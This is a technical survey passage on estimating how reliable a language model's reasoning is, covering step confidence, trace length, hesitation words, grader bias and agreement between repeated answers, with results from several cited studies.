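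*Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked whether Akira Kurosawa or Quentin Tarantino won an Academy Award first. The model dates Kurosawa's first award to 1980. The answer key has 1951, but Kurosawa is the right answer either way because Tarantino's first award came in 1994. Earlier research on JEMHopQA, a set of Japanese questions that link facts, found right answers with wrong evidence in 31% of cases.

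### Carrying an early doubt forward

Software computes a confidence for each step by splitting the trace, for example at line breaks, and averaging a token score within each part. The best choice of tokens may depend on the task. Lee, Kim and colleagues use step confidence to decide when a larger model should take over from a smaller one in *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2025). They average only over tokens in mathematical expressions for mathematics, but include every token for linked facts because a filter for mathematical symbols would discard names such as "Texas".

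The Recurrent Confidence Chain, which Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, propose, combines the steps into a running score. In each step, it keeps the tokens with strong attention links to the step before and averages their probabilities to get qᵢ. It then updates the running confidence:

pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁, starting from p₁ = q₁

The value after the last step is the confidence in the answer. The weight δ determines how much the current step counts and typically worked best between 0.2 and 0.6.

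Suppose δ is 0.4 and four steps have confidences of 0.5, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.95. The running confidence starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.68, 0.79 and then 0.85. The product of the four confidences is 0.43. If the doubtful step comes last instead of first, the final running confidence is 0.77.

An early doubt therefore still affects the final score, but its effect shrinks with each later step. The first of n steps has a weight of (1 − δ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is 0.22 for four steps and 0.01 for ten. This weighting is poorly suited to a long calculation in which everything depends on the first line. A product gives an early doubt the same effect however many steps follow it.

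Mao and Venkat tested the method on mathematics questions from GAOKAO, the Chinese university entrance exam, and on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. The calibration errors were:

| Method | Qwen3 8B, GAOKAO | Qwen3 8B, CLadder | Gemma 3 12B, GAOKAO | Gemma 3 12B, CLadder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tokens only | 0.190 | 0.212 | 0.188 | 0.202 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.140 | 0.126 | 0.143 | 0.113 |
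| Agreement | 0.122 | 0.114 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Attention chain | 0.101 | 0.064 | 0.134 | 0.101 |
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | 0.036 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.110 |

The new method has the lowest error in three of the four columns. But a constant confidence can also be perfectly calibrated, and Mao and Venkat do not report AUROC. They report log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability a method gave to the actual outcome (lower is better). If the answer-token scores were all close to 1, as in other studies, the first row implies that the models were right about 80% of the time. A constant confidence equal to each model's accuracy would then have a log loss of about 0.49 and 0.52 for Qwen3 and 0.48 and 0.50 for Gemma 3. The Recurrent Confidence Chain scored 0.445 and 0.549 for Qwen3 and 0.484 and 0.530 for Gemma 3. By this estimate, it beat a constant only for Qwen3 on GAOKAO. The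 study also doesn't test whether low step scores coincide with faulty steps.

### Graphs built from several traces

A single trace contains only the path the model happened to take. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GUT*, combine several traces into a graph that also includes the alternatives:

1. The model solves the problem several times in small steps. Liang and colleagues recommend nine attempts.
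2. A small language model compares the steps and merges any two that imply each other.
3. The software computes an uncertainty for each merged step from its token probabilities.
4. It reduces the graph to one number.

They tried three ways to do the last step. The first adds up the uncertainty at the stage with the most alternatives, and the second adds it up along the longest path. The third treats the graph as a neural network and passes uncertainty forward from step to step until it reaches a node that connects to every final answer. Uncertainty at an early step can then affect the result through all the paths that follow from it.

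The third method, which uses a graph, worked best overall. With Qwen3 4B, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.866 on GSM8K, 0.801 on MATH-500 and 0.895 on harder competition problems. The best competing method listed for GSM8K reached 0.654. This comparison needs some caution because several competitors scored far below 0.5. One had an AUROC of 0.254 on GSM8K, and reversing its scores would raise that to 0.746. The graph method would still be ahead, but by much less.

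Merging equivalent steps mattered more to this method than token probabilities did, so most of its information seems to come from agreement between traces. Liang and colleagues also trained models to reduce their uncertainty. On MATH-500, this training lowered Qwen3 4B's graph score by 20% and raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 57.0%. Another form of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 61.0% but left the graph score unchanged, so a model can become more accurate without becoming measurably more certain.

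The graph score applies to a whole question, so part of its AUROC may reflect how hard each question is. Each step also has its own uncertainty, but the researchers didn't compare these values with marks for individual steps. Their datasets cover mathematics, logic and exam questions, but none is specifically designed to test linked facts.

### Confidence in each supporting fact

Ishii and colleagues measured models' confidence in the intermediate facts and the final answer. They had models answer 1,000 questions from JEMHopQA, first writing each supporting fact as a triple, such as (Akira Kurosawa, year of first Academy Award, 1951). In the main version, each model responded to each question ten times, and the confidence in a fact was the share of responses that included it. GPT-4.1 graded the facts and answers, and it agreed with human judges in 93% to 100% of the cases checked.

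A chain needs all its facts to be right, so the researchers used the lowest confidence among them to detect right answers with wrong evidence. The AUROCs were:

| Signal | Phi-4 | GPT-4.1 mini | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence in any fact | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Confidence in the answer | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Stated confidence in the whole chain | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.52 |

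The same sampling method scored the answer and the individual facts, so the gap between those two rows is good evidence for looking at single facts. On an English dataset, single-fact scores beat answer confidence by 0.10 to 0.26. However, the test measures whether some fact in the chain is wrong, and the lowest-scoring fact may not be the wrong one. A comparison such as Kurosawa against Tarantino also has no natural first step, because neither date depends on the other.

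Ishii and colleagues examined 90 wrong facts that appeared in all ten responses. They found that 49% were numbers or dates close to the right ones, such as 1873 instead of 1871, and another 38% confused similar names or entities. The same confident false beliefs limit confidence signals for single-fact recall.

Writing out the facts and their confidences also changed the confidence in the answer. Calibration error fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for GPT-4.1 mini, using agreement, and from 0.42 to 0.24 for Llama 4 Maverick, using stated confidence. It rose slightly for Phi-4, from 0.14 to 0.16.

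### Finding the faulty step

Some researchers try to locate errors with probes that read a model's activations. Stepwise confidence attribution, a method from Liu, Chen and colleagues, needs only text. It assumes that correct solutions to a problem share many intermediate results, even if their wording and order differ.

For each question, the researchers sampled 20 traces and used the known answer to identify the correct ones. The simpler version of their method scores a step by its similarity in meaning to steps in those correct traces. The other version, GIBS, represents a trace as a graph of intermediate results and trains a small neural network to predict which steps the trace shares with correct traces. The trained network can score a new trace without the known answer.

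GPT-4o marked each step as right or wrong with access to the correct answer. The table shows AUROCs for separating right steps from wrong ones. "Closest match" is a simple version that uses the most similar step in each correct trace.

| Dataset | Model | Token probability | Token entropy | Closest match | GIBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.479 | 0.411 | 0.710 | 0.691 |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.370 | 0.520 | 0.745 | 0.729 |
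| GSM8K | Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.385 | 0.462 | 0.660 | 0.789 |
| MATH | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.514 | 0.512 | 0.517 | 0.586 |
| MATH | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.409 | 0.519 | 0.531 | 0.581 |
| MATH | Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.384 | 0.519 | 0.604 | 0.695 |
| MoreHopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.401 | 0.551 | 0.494 | 0.647 |
| MoreHopQA | DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.246 | 0.610 | 0.666 | 0.808 |
| MoreHopQA | Phi-4 Reasoning | 0.320 | 0.601 | 0.580 | 0.662 |

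Closest match requires knowing which traces reached the right answer, which a user wouldn't know. When the researchers instead trained GIBS on traces that agreed with the majority answer, its AUROC on MoreHopQA hardly changed for Phi-4 (0.661) and fell slightly for DeepSeek (0.784). It fell to 0.573 for Llama, because Llama's majority answers were much less reliable for identifying correct traces.

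The AUROC of average token probability was usually below 0.5, meaning that wrong steps tended to have higher probabilities than right ones. This may be partly because the steps after an error follow naturally from it. The researchers repeated the MoreHopQA test, leaving out every wrong step after the first in each trace. The AUROC rose from 0.401 to 0.494 for Llama and from 0.320 to 0.472 for Phi-4, but only from 0.246 to 0.301 for DeepSeek.

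On these first errors, GIBS had AUROCs of 0.616 for Llama, 0.789 for DeepSeek and 0.684 for Phi-4. Token entropy had AUROCs of 0.557, 0.600 and 0.684, so it matched the trained network for Phi-4. These figures compare first errors with correct steps from all traces, which is easier to measure than whether a signal finds the error within a single trace. In a small human check of single traces, the step with the lowest GIBS score was the faulty one in 40 of 50 DeepSeek traces and 30 of 50 Phi-4 traces.

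The researchers ran the first-error test only on MoreHopQA, so its results can't be compared with results for mathematics. Across all errors, GIBS averaged 0.74 on GSM8K, 0.71 on MoreHopQA and 0.62 on MATH. The difference between easy and hard mathematics was larger than the difference between easy mathematics and linked facts. Entropy differed more clearly between the two kinds of task, averaging 0.59 on MoreHopQA, 0.46 on GSM8K and 0.52 on MATH. When a step recalls or selects a name, the uncertainty may appear at that name, as it does in a short factual answer.

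MoreHopQA, however, tests more than recall. One question asks for the palindromic number closest to the year in which the publisher of the *Bellingham Review* was founded. The prompt includes a passage with both relevant dates, 1977 for the magazine and 1886 for its publisher, Western Washington University. The model has to link the magazine to the university, find the right date and then do some arithmetic. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' example, the model got the link wrong and used the magazine's date, and the method gave those early steps low confidence.

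The weak results on MATH may also depend on which models were used and how their work was marked. On PRM800K, a collection of GPT-4's mathematics solutions in which people marked every step, closest match had an AUROC of 0.767. Averaging over all the steps in each correct trace, instead of using only the closest, raised this to 0.818. GIBS reached only 0.656, probably because these solutions are ordinary text, which the researchers treated as a chain of sentences without the graph structure the network normally uses.

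## Trace length and hesitation words

Trace length requires neither token probabilities nor several attempts at the same question. Longer traces tend to end in wrong answers more often.

One likely reason is that harder problems take more steps, and each step is another chance to make a mistake. A model may also write more because an attempt is going badly, for example when it reaches an implausible result, writes "wait" and tries another method. Suppose a model answers the pencil problem in 60 tokens on one run, but takes 400 on another because it keeps switching between two readings. The problem is equally hard both times, but the second answer is probably less reliable. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" tend to appear where token entropy is high, so their count is a signal closely related to entropy.

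### Length in six reasoning models

Devic and colleagues tested trace length in six reasoning models derived from Qwen2.5, using 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets. Two of the datasets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, ask for short factual answers. The other eight are multiple-choice. One of these asks the model to predict people's incomes from census data, and the rest cover medicine, science and general knowledge.

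For comparison, the researchers also asked each model how confident it was, using three prompts. One asked for a phrase such as "highly likely", one for a number from 0 to 100, and one for five guesses with a confidence for each. They then combined the two signals by rescaling each to the same mean and spread and adding them up, with shorter traces counting as more confident. This requires no marked answers. The AUROCs, averaged over all prompts and datasets, were:

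| Model | Trace length | Stated confidence | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.601 | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| iw-SFT 32B | 0.732 | 0.725 | 0.762 |
| OpenThinker2 32B | 0.745 | 0.723 | 0.772 |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 0.715 | 0.726 | 0.756 |
| R1-Distill 32B | 0.672 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (no reasoning training) | 0.566 | 0.614 | 0.622 |
| Nemotron 7B | 0.669 | 0.654 | 0.695 |
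| OpenThinker3 7B | 0.622 | 0.607 | 0.649 |

In all six reasoning models, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.03 of that of stated confidence. The two signals overlap only partly, since their sum had a higher AUROC than either alone in 110 of the 120 combinations of 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, prompt and dataset. When the prompt asked only for an answer and not for a confidence rating, the average AUROC of trace length changed by no more than 0.005 in the three 32-billion-parameter models tested.

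Length was a much weaker signal in the two Qwen2.5 models without reasoning training. Devic and colleagues conclude that this training fundamentally changes how length relates to accuracy. But the six reasoning models are not very independent, because they all started from Qwen2.5 and learned, directly or through a parent model, from traces written by DeepSeek-R1. Other researchers had already found that DeepSeek-R1 writes more when it is wrong.

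The averages for the ordinary models also hide an exception. On TriviaQA, length had an AUROC of 0.759 in Qwen2.5 32B with the five-guess prompt, compared with 0.608 with each of the other prompts. Perhaps the model listed more guesses when it was unsure. If so, length may be informative without reasoning training when the prompt leads the model to write more when unsure.

Trace length was least useful on SuperGPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level questions. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning models answered 39% to 46% of them correctly, and length had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.64.

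The token limit could have raised the scores somewhat. The main tests stopped each response at 4,096 tokens, and a trace that reaches the limit without an answer is wrong and long. In a separate run with an 8,192-token limit, length still had an average AUROC of 0.728 for OpenThinker2 and 0.693 for Skywork-OR1, so unfinished traces probably explain only a small part of the result.

### Controls for difficulty and training bias

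Devic and colleagues tested whether trace length only reflects how hard a question is by running OpenThinker2 on 10,000 mathematics problems that a language model had rated for difficulty. Correct traces grew longer as difficulty rose. But length also distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance among problems with the same rating, including the hardest.

This is only a partial control, because problems with the same rating can still differ in difficulty for a particular model. Comparing several attempts at the same problem would be stricter. Althoubi generated eight attempts per problem and found that weighting each attempt's vote by its length never significantly improved on a plain majority vote. However, weighting by any signal rarely changed the winning answer, so this test could easily have missed a modest effect.

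Another possible explanation is the training method. Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to a problem and reinforces the better ones. The standard version divides each response's reward or penalty by its length, so a penalty of 1 becomes 0.001 per token for a wrong response of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.00025 per token for one of 4,000. Training therefore favors longer responses among wrong answers and shorter responses among right ones. This formula alone could make length predict errors.

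Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on competition mathematics with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes GRPO's length bias by omitting the division by length. The average AUROC of length rose from 0.558 to 0.585 with GRPO and to 0.591 with Dr. GRPO, so the increase doesn't require the bias. But the increase is small, and both models remained below the six reasoning models in the main test. The bias could still have contributed to those models' results, since DeepSeek's developers used GRPO to train R1.

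### Counting "maybe" and "wait"

To test forking tokens as a signal, Devic and colleagues found the 50 tokens with the highest average entropy in each dataset and counted how often they appeared in each trace. For OpenThinker2, the count had an average AUROC of 0.738, compared with 0.728 for trace length. Combining the two gave 0.739, almost no improvement. The count's correlation with trace length was typically above 0.8.

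Counting a single word could be as informative as measuring trace length. "Maybe" was the best token on seven of the ten datasets, and counting it on TriviaQA gave an AUROC of 0.814, against 0.810 for length. These results somewhat overstate how informative the word is, because the researchers used the marked answers to pick the best token for each dataset. They also tried a fixed list of six words: "maybe", "perhaps", "possibly", "considering", "however" and "or". Counting these worked about as well as length. But "or" is common in any long English text, so the count would rise with length even if the trace contained no hesitation.

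Devic and colleagues see forking tokens as a major reason why trace length works as a confidence signal. Althoubi argues instead that hesitation counts work because they measure length. Counting expressions such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3 8B's responses to MATH-500 gave an AUROC of 0.807. To remove the effect of length, Althoubi ranked the responses by both measures, used the length ranks to predict the hesitation ranks, and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

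A simpler correction, dividing the number of hesitation words by the response's length, did less damage. It gave an AUROC of 0.611, so the frequency of hesitation words was still somewhat informative. The rank correction may also go too far. For Gemma 3 12B, it lowered the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, a strong signal in the wrong direction. If most of a model's responses contain no hesitation words, they tie at zero, and only their lengths distinguish them after the correction. The corrected score could then be measuring length in reverse.

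Hesitation words may add a little more on factual questions. On NonambigQA, the six-word list had an AUROC 0.011 to 0.042 higher than length for all four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models with both prompts tested. The word "maybe" may often introduce a competing answer when a model is trying to recall a name, but only another method in a long calculation. On TriviaQA, though, neither signal was consistently better.

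### Mathematics and multiple choice

Althoubi also tested whether length depends on reasoning training. The study compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, two Olmo 3 reasoning models, and two Gemma 3 models that it classes as having no reasoning training. The results on MATH-500 were:

| Model | Reasoning | Mean tokens per response | AUROC of length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 771 | 0.929 |
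| Olmo 3 Think 7B | Yes | 6,105 | 0.897 |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 859 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3 8B | On | 5,251 | 0.868 |
| Qwen3 32B | On | 4,376 | 0.865 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | Yes | 5,155 | 0.857 |
| Qwen3 32B | Off | 878 | 0.854 |
| Qwen3 8B | Off | 1,200 | 0.838 |

Trace length predicted correctness with a mean AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without it. Althoubi had predicted that length would be more closely tied to correctness in the reasoning models, and reports that this was wrong. The Qwen3 models had reasoning training even when the reasoning mode was off, so the best evidence that length can predict correctness without such training comes from the two Gemma models.

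Length was much less informative on multiple-choice questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.521 to 0.798 on the two multiple-choice datasets and from 0.757 to 0.965 on the three sets of open-ended mathematics problems. Althoubi therefore proposes that answer format explains the disagreement with Devic and colleagues, who used mostly multiple-choice questions. On this account, those questions produced responses of similar length, while responses to open-ended mathematics problems vary widely in length with the difficulty of the problem. Multiple-choice questions also allow lucky guesses, which limit how well any signal can predict correctness.

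Answer format alone doesn't explain the earlier results very well. In the four 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that Devic and colleagues tested, length had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and 0.66 to 0.75 on NonambigQA, both of which have free-form answers. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, it had AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.82. In Althoubi's study, every open-ended dataset was also a mathematics dataset, so the effects of format and subject are hard to separate. Multiple-choice questions also don't necessarily keep responses short. With reasoning on, Qwen3 8B wrote an average of 9,458 tokens per question on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, and 5,251 on MATH-500.

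Length also transferred poorly to new datasets. In all eight model settings, its AUROC was 0.079 to 0.220 lower on the other four datasets combined than on MATH-500. No other signal in the comparison dropped more, except for two near-ties with agreement. But 498 of the 671 problems in those four datasets were multiple-choice, so the drop may largely reflect the difference between formats.

Some of the high scores on competition mathematics come from failures that are easy to detect. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, 28% of Qwen3 8B's errors in reasoning mode were responses without an answer, mostly because they reached the 32,768-token limit. Length identifies these failures, but so would checking whether there is an answer. On MATH-500, responses without an answer made up only about a tenth of the same model's errors.

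A length cutoff chosen on one dataset may be useless on another, even if length ranks answers well on both. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 8B averaged about 4,900 tokens on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 16,100 on AIME. Rejecting every response over 8,000 tokens would discard many correct AIME answers. Changing the reasoning mode also changes typical lengths, so each setting needs its own cutoff.

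### Length on factual questions

Liu's arithmetic results, where length had an AUROC of 0.849 on GSM8K, agree with those on MATH-500. Keeping only the half of responses ranked most reliable by length raised accuracy to 96.0%, compared with 93.2% when ranking by entropy. Liu mostly explains this by failed steps that make wrong responses longer, which fits the other studies, but one passage describes wrong answers in mathematics as systematically shorter.

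Liu found that length was close to chance as a confidence signal on TruthfulQA's popular misconceptions, but the TriviaQA results show that it doesn't fail on all factual questions. The TruthfulQA responses may have been too short for length to vary much. Several of Liu's TruthfulQA experiments capped answers at 40 tokens, and in one of them the answers averaged 27 words, so many probably reached the limit.

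The difference between recall and calculation may instead depend on whether the task requires the model to write more. A harder mathematics problem usually needs more written steps, whether or not the model has had reasoning training. Recalling a name needs none, so length can reflect uncertainty only if the model has learned to consider several candidates in writing. The NonambigQA results fit this explanation. With the phrase and number prompts, length had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.53 in the ordinary Qwen2.5 32B, but 0.67 to 0.75 in the reasoning models of the same size. Testing the same models on both recall and mathematics would check this more directly.

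### When the grader is biased by length

A biased grader can make length look like a good confidence signal even when it contains no information. ROUGE-L, a common measure for free-form answers, looks for the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital of Australia is Canberra", all of the reference appears in the answer, but only one of the answer's six words matches. The usual version of the score, F1, combines these two proportions:

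F1 = 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1) ≈ 0.29

Many studies count an answer as correct only if this score is at least 0.5, so they would mark the sentence wrong. The single word "Canberra" would score 1.

Suppose a model gives ten short answers and ten long ones, and half of each group are right. Length doesn't predict correctness here, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks all the long answers wrong, five short answers count as right, and five short and ten long ones count as wrong. Each answer marked right is then shorter than two-thirds of those marked wrong and ties with the rest, so the measured AUROC is 0.83.

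Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this effect in practice. They tested eight confidence methods with seven ways of grading answers, using four models and four question-answering datasets. Length alone was competitive with the other methods when the grader measured word overlap or used BERTScore, which compares numerical representations of words, but it came last when a language model judged the answers.

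Grading errors that depend on length can favor any confidence signal that also depends on length, such as the product of all token probabilities. Random grading errors don't systematically favor one confidence method over another.

Santilli and colleagues compared the graders with human judgments of 450 answers and found that language-model judges agreed with people most closely. They recommend such judges but advise checking them against people on each new task, because a judge can be biased. For example, its errors may depend on writing style, or be related to the confidence signal if the same model produces both the grade and the signal.

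Grading bias is unlikely to explain the main results on trace length. Althoubi used exact matching, which doesn't penalize a correct answer for the length of the trace before it. A small exception was multiple-choice questions, where the grader marked any response it couldn't match to an option as wrong. This happened with 7% of Gemma 3 12B's responses on GPQA-Diamond, and such responses tended to be longer. Devic and colleagues used Qwen2.5 32B, one of the models they tested, as the judge, but eight of their ten datasets were multiple-choice, which leaves less room for judging errors.

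Even with perfect grading, most of a new signal's score may come from length. For OpenThinker2, the probability of the whole response had an average AUROC of 0.744, only 0.016 higher than length in the same test, although it requires access to token probabilities. Althoubi therefore recommends reporting the score for length alone beside that of any new signal, or removing the effect of length first. Another useful test is whether combining the new signal with length works better than length alone. Entropy added nothing to length on GSM8K, but adding stated confidence to length raised the average AUROC for OpenThinker2 from 0.745 to 0.772.

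## Agreement between repeated answers

Agreement compares several attempts at the same question, unlike token probabilities and trace length, which describe a single attempt. The model answers the question k times, and the confidence in the most common answer is the share of attempts that gave it. If seven of ten attempts at the pencil problem give 81, the most common answer is 81 and its agreement is 0.7.

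Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed the method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, mainly to get better answers rather than to measure confidence. They had Google's PaLM 540B write 40 reasoning traces for each question and took the most common answer, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%.

### Estimating the overall answer probability

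Each attempt generates a new trace, so the share of attempts that end in a given answer estimates p(a | q), the probability of that answer across all possible traces. A single trace does not show this probability, which is about 0.59 for the answer 42 in the word problem with two readings.

The estimate is rough when k is small. With ten attempts, its standard error is √(0.59 × 0.41 / 10) ≈ 0.16, and with 40 it is 0.08. The share of the winning answer also tends to be too high in small samples. With two attempts, it can't be lower than 0.5. Many studies sample at a temperature below 1, which favors the most likely token at every position and usually raises agreement further.

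Sampling more answers can't correct the model's own errors. *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (2025) divides the total error into estimation error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows, and model error, which does not. If the right answer to the word problem is 36 but the model favors 42, extra attempts only make 42 more certain to be the most common answer.

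### Semantic entropy

Software can compare numbers directly, but "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" need to count as the same answer. Semantic entropy, which *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced, measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. The version that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* has three steps:

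1. The model answers the question ten times.
2. A language model checks whether two answers imply each other, given the question. If the implication holds in both directions, they go into the same cluster.
3. The software estimates the probability P(c) of each cluster c from the token probabilities of its answers, then computes the entropy over clusters.

SE = − Σ P(c) × log P(c)

If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of answers in each cluster can replace P(c). Farquhar and colleagues found that this worked about as well.

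Suppose seven of ten answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The entropy is 1.16 bits. If all three wrong answers meant Sydney, it would be 0.88 bits. Agreement is 0.7 in both cases, because it depends only on the share of the most common answer. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) divides the entropy by log k, where k is the number of answers, to get a score between 0 and 1. The score is 0.35 in the first case.

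The clustering step can go wrong. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998. Because the year alone doesn't imply the full date, the answers formed two clusters, and the model appeared uncertain even though its answers were correct.

Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without clustering and 0.698 for a version of p(True). Four of the five datasets contained factual questions and the fifth contained word problems, but the models answered everything in one sentence, so the experiment did not test long reasoning traces. For very short factual answers, first-token confidence works about as well and takes less compute.

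Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. The researchers say the method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong.

### The assumption that wrong answers scatter

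Agreement indicates correctness only if right answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. Wang and colleagues expected this because several valid solutions to a problem can lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. The assumption is plausible for arithmetic, where a slip can produce almost any number. It is weaker for multiple-choice questions, which offer only a few wrong answers, and for facts that many people get wrong in the same way.

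Althoubi measures how far the assumption holds with a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem are identical. If n attempts are wrong and nₐ of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the wrong answers

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and three are right. The result of the vote depends on the other five:

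| How the five wrong answers split | Collision index | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | (4 × 3) / (5 × 4) = 0.6 | A wrong answer wins by 4 to 3 |
| 2, 1, 1 and 1 | (2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.1 | The right answer wins by 3 to 2 |

The model is equally accurate in both rows. Agreement is higher in the first (0.5 against 0.375), where the winning answer is wrong.

Repeated attempts at hard multiple-choice questions often give the same wrong answer. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, had two small models answer each of the 198 science questions in GPQA-Diamond at least 64 times. Compared with a single attempt, a vote over 64 attempts lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of questions for Qwen2.5 7B and on 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. If a model chooses the right option 30% of the time and one particular wrong option 50% of the time, a vote over many attempts will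 almost always select that wrong option. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the vote helped a lot on some other questions.

Even among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Llama's single-attempt accuracy was barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its result is weak evidence about more capable models.

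Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem in a larger model. GPT-4.1's agreement exceeded 0.8 in 77% of the GPQA-Diamond results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. According to Althoubi, part of this agreement came from the position of the options, because shuffling them lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. Althoubi also notes that the data came from separate runs by members of a graduate course, without a record of the exact model versions, so the 48% is imprecise.

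### The same weights with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually also differ from other models in size and training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning on agreement. Althoubi avoided this problem by testing Qwen3 8B and 32B with reasoning on and off, keeping each model's weights, prompts and sampling settings the same.

The 1,171 problems came from five datasets: MATH-500, the AIME and AMC competitions, and the multiple-choice sets GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The four Qwen3 settings and four other models each attempted every problem eight times, giving 74,944 responses. The Qwen3 results are below. "Mostly wrong" is the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were right.

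| Dataset | Model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 3.4% | 11.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| AIME | 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 17.0% | 79.8% |
| AIME | 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 13.9% | 78.7% |
| AMC | 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 6.0% | 30.5% |
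| AMC | 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 4.8% | 31.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 8B | 0.771 | 0.650 | 33.9% | 47.0% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 32B | 0.744 | 0.609 | 27.3% | 38.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 8B | 0.748 | 0.601 | 15.0% | 21.4% |
| MMLU-Pro | 32B | 0.771 | 0.590 | 11.4% | 18.6% |

The collision index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be about 1 in 1,000. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because both model sizes answered the same problems.

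The two modes also made errors on different problems. The index requires at least two wrong answers per problem. For Qwen3 8B on MATH-500, only 25 problems had that many with reasoning on, compared with 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis using only problems that qualified in both modes. The index was again higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, and the median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124. Most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, so the evidence is mainly their consistent direction.

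Althoubi also counted distinct answers. On MATH-500, Qwen3 8B gave 339 with reasoning on and 522 with it off. This is weaker evidence, since a more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to add to the count. Errors in the answer key could also raise the collision index, because a better solver would repeatedly reach the same correct answer and the grader would mark it wrong each time.

Training may contribute to the concentration of errors. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) generated 256 responses per question from two small models before and after reinforcement learning. The entropy of the final answers was lower after training at every level of difficulty, even on questions that the original model almost never solved. However, the two modes of Qwen3 have the same training history, so the difference between them must come from the long trace itself or from training that affected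 one mode more than the other.

### Effects on voting

If more than half of the attempts are right, the right answer wins the vote however the wrong ones are distributed. Errors can therefore decide the vote only on the remaining problems, which Althoubi calls the "danger zone". On average, reasoning reduced this set from 36.9% of problems to 13.6%, a factor of 2.7. The factor was about 1.4 on GPQA-Diamond and 5 to 6.5 on AMC. This reduction is largely the gain in accuracy measured another way, and the set includes problems that no attempt got right, which voting cannot solve.

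Reasoning therefore makes wrong answers more likely to coincide, which hurts voting, but it also leaves fewer problems on which this matters. On MATH-500, voting raised the accuracy of Qwen3 8B from 94.8% to 96.4% with reasoning on and from 84.4% to 89.4% with it off. The gain was about three times as large with reasoning off, but voting removed a little under a third of the errors in both modes.

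On problems where one to three of the eight attempts were right, the vote was less accurate with reasoning on. For Qwen3 8B, it was right on 6.7% of these problems with reasoning on and 13.0% with it off. For the 32B model, the figures were 14.9% and 20.1%. Few problems fall in this group when reasoning is on, and Althoubi doesn't treat the difference as established.

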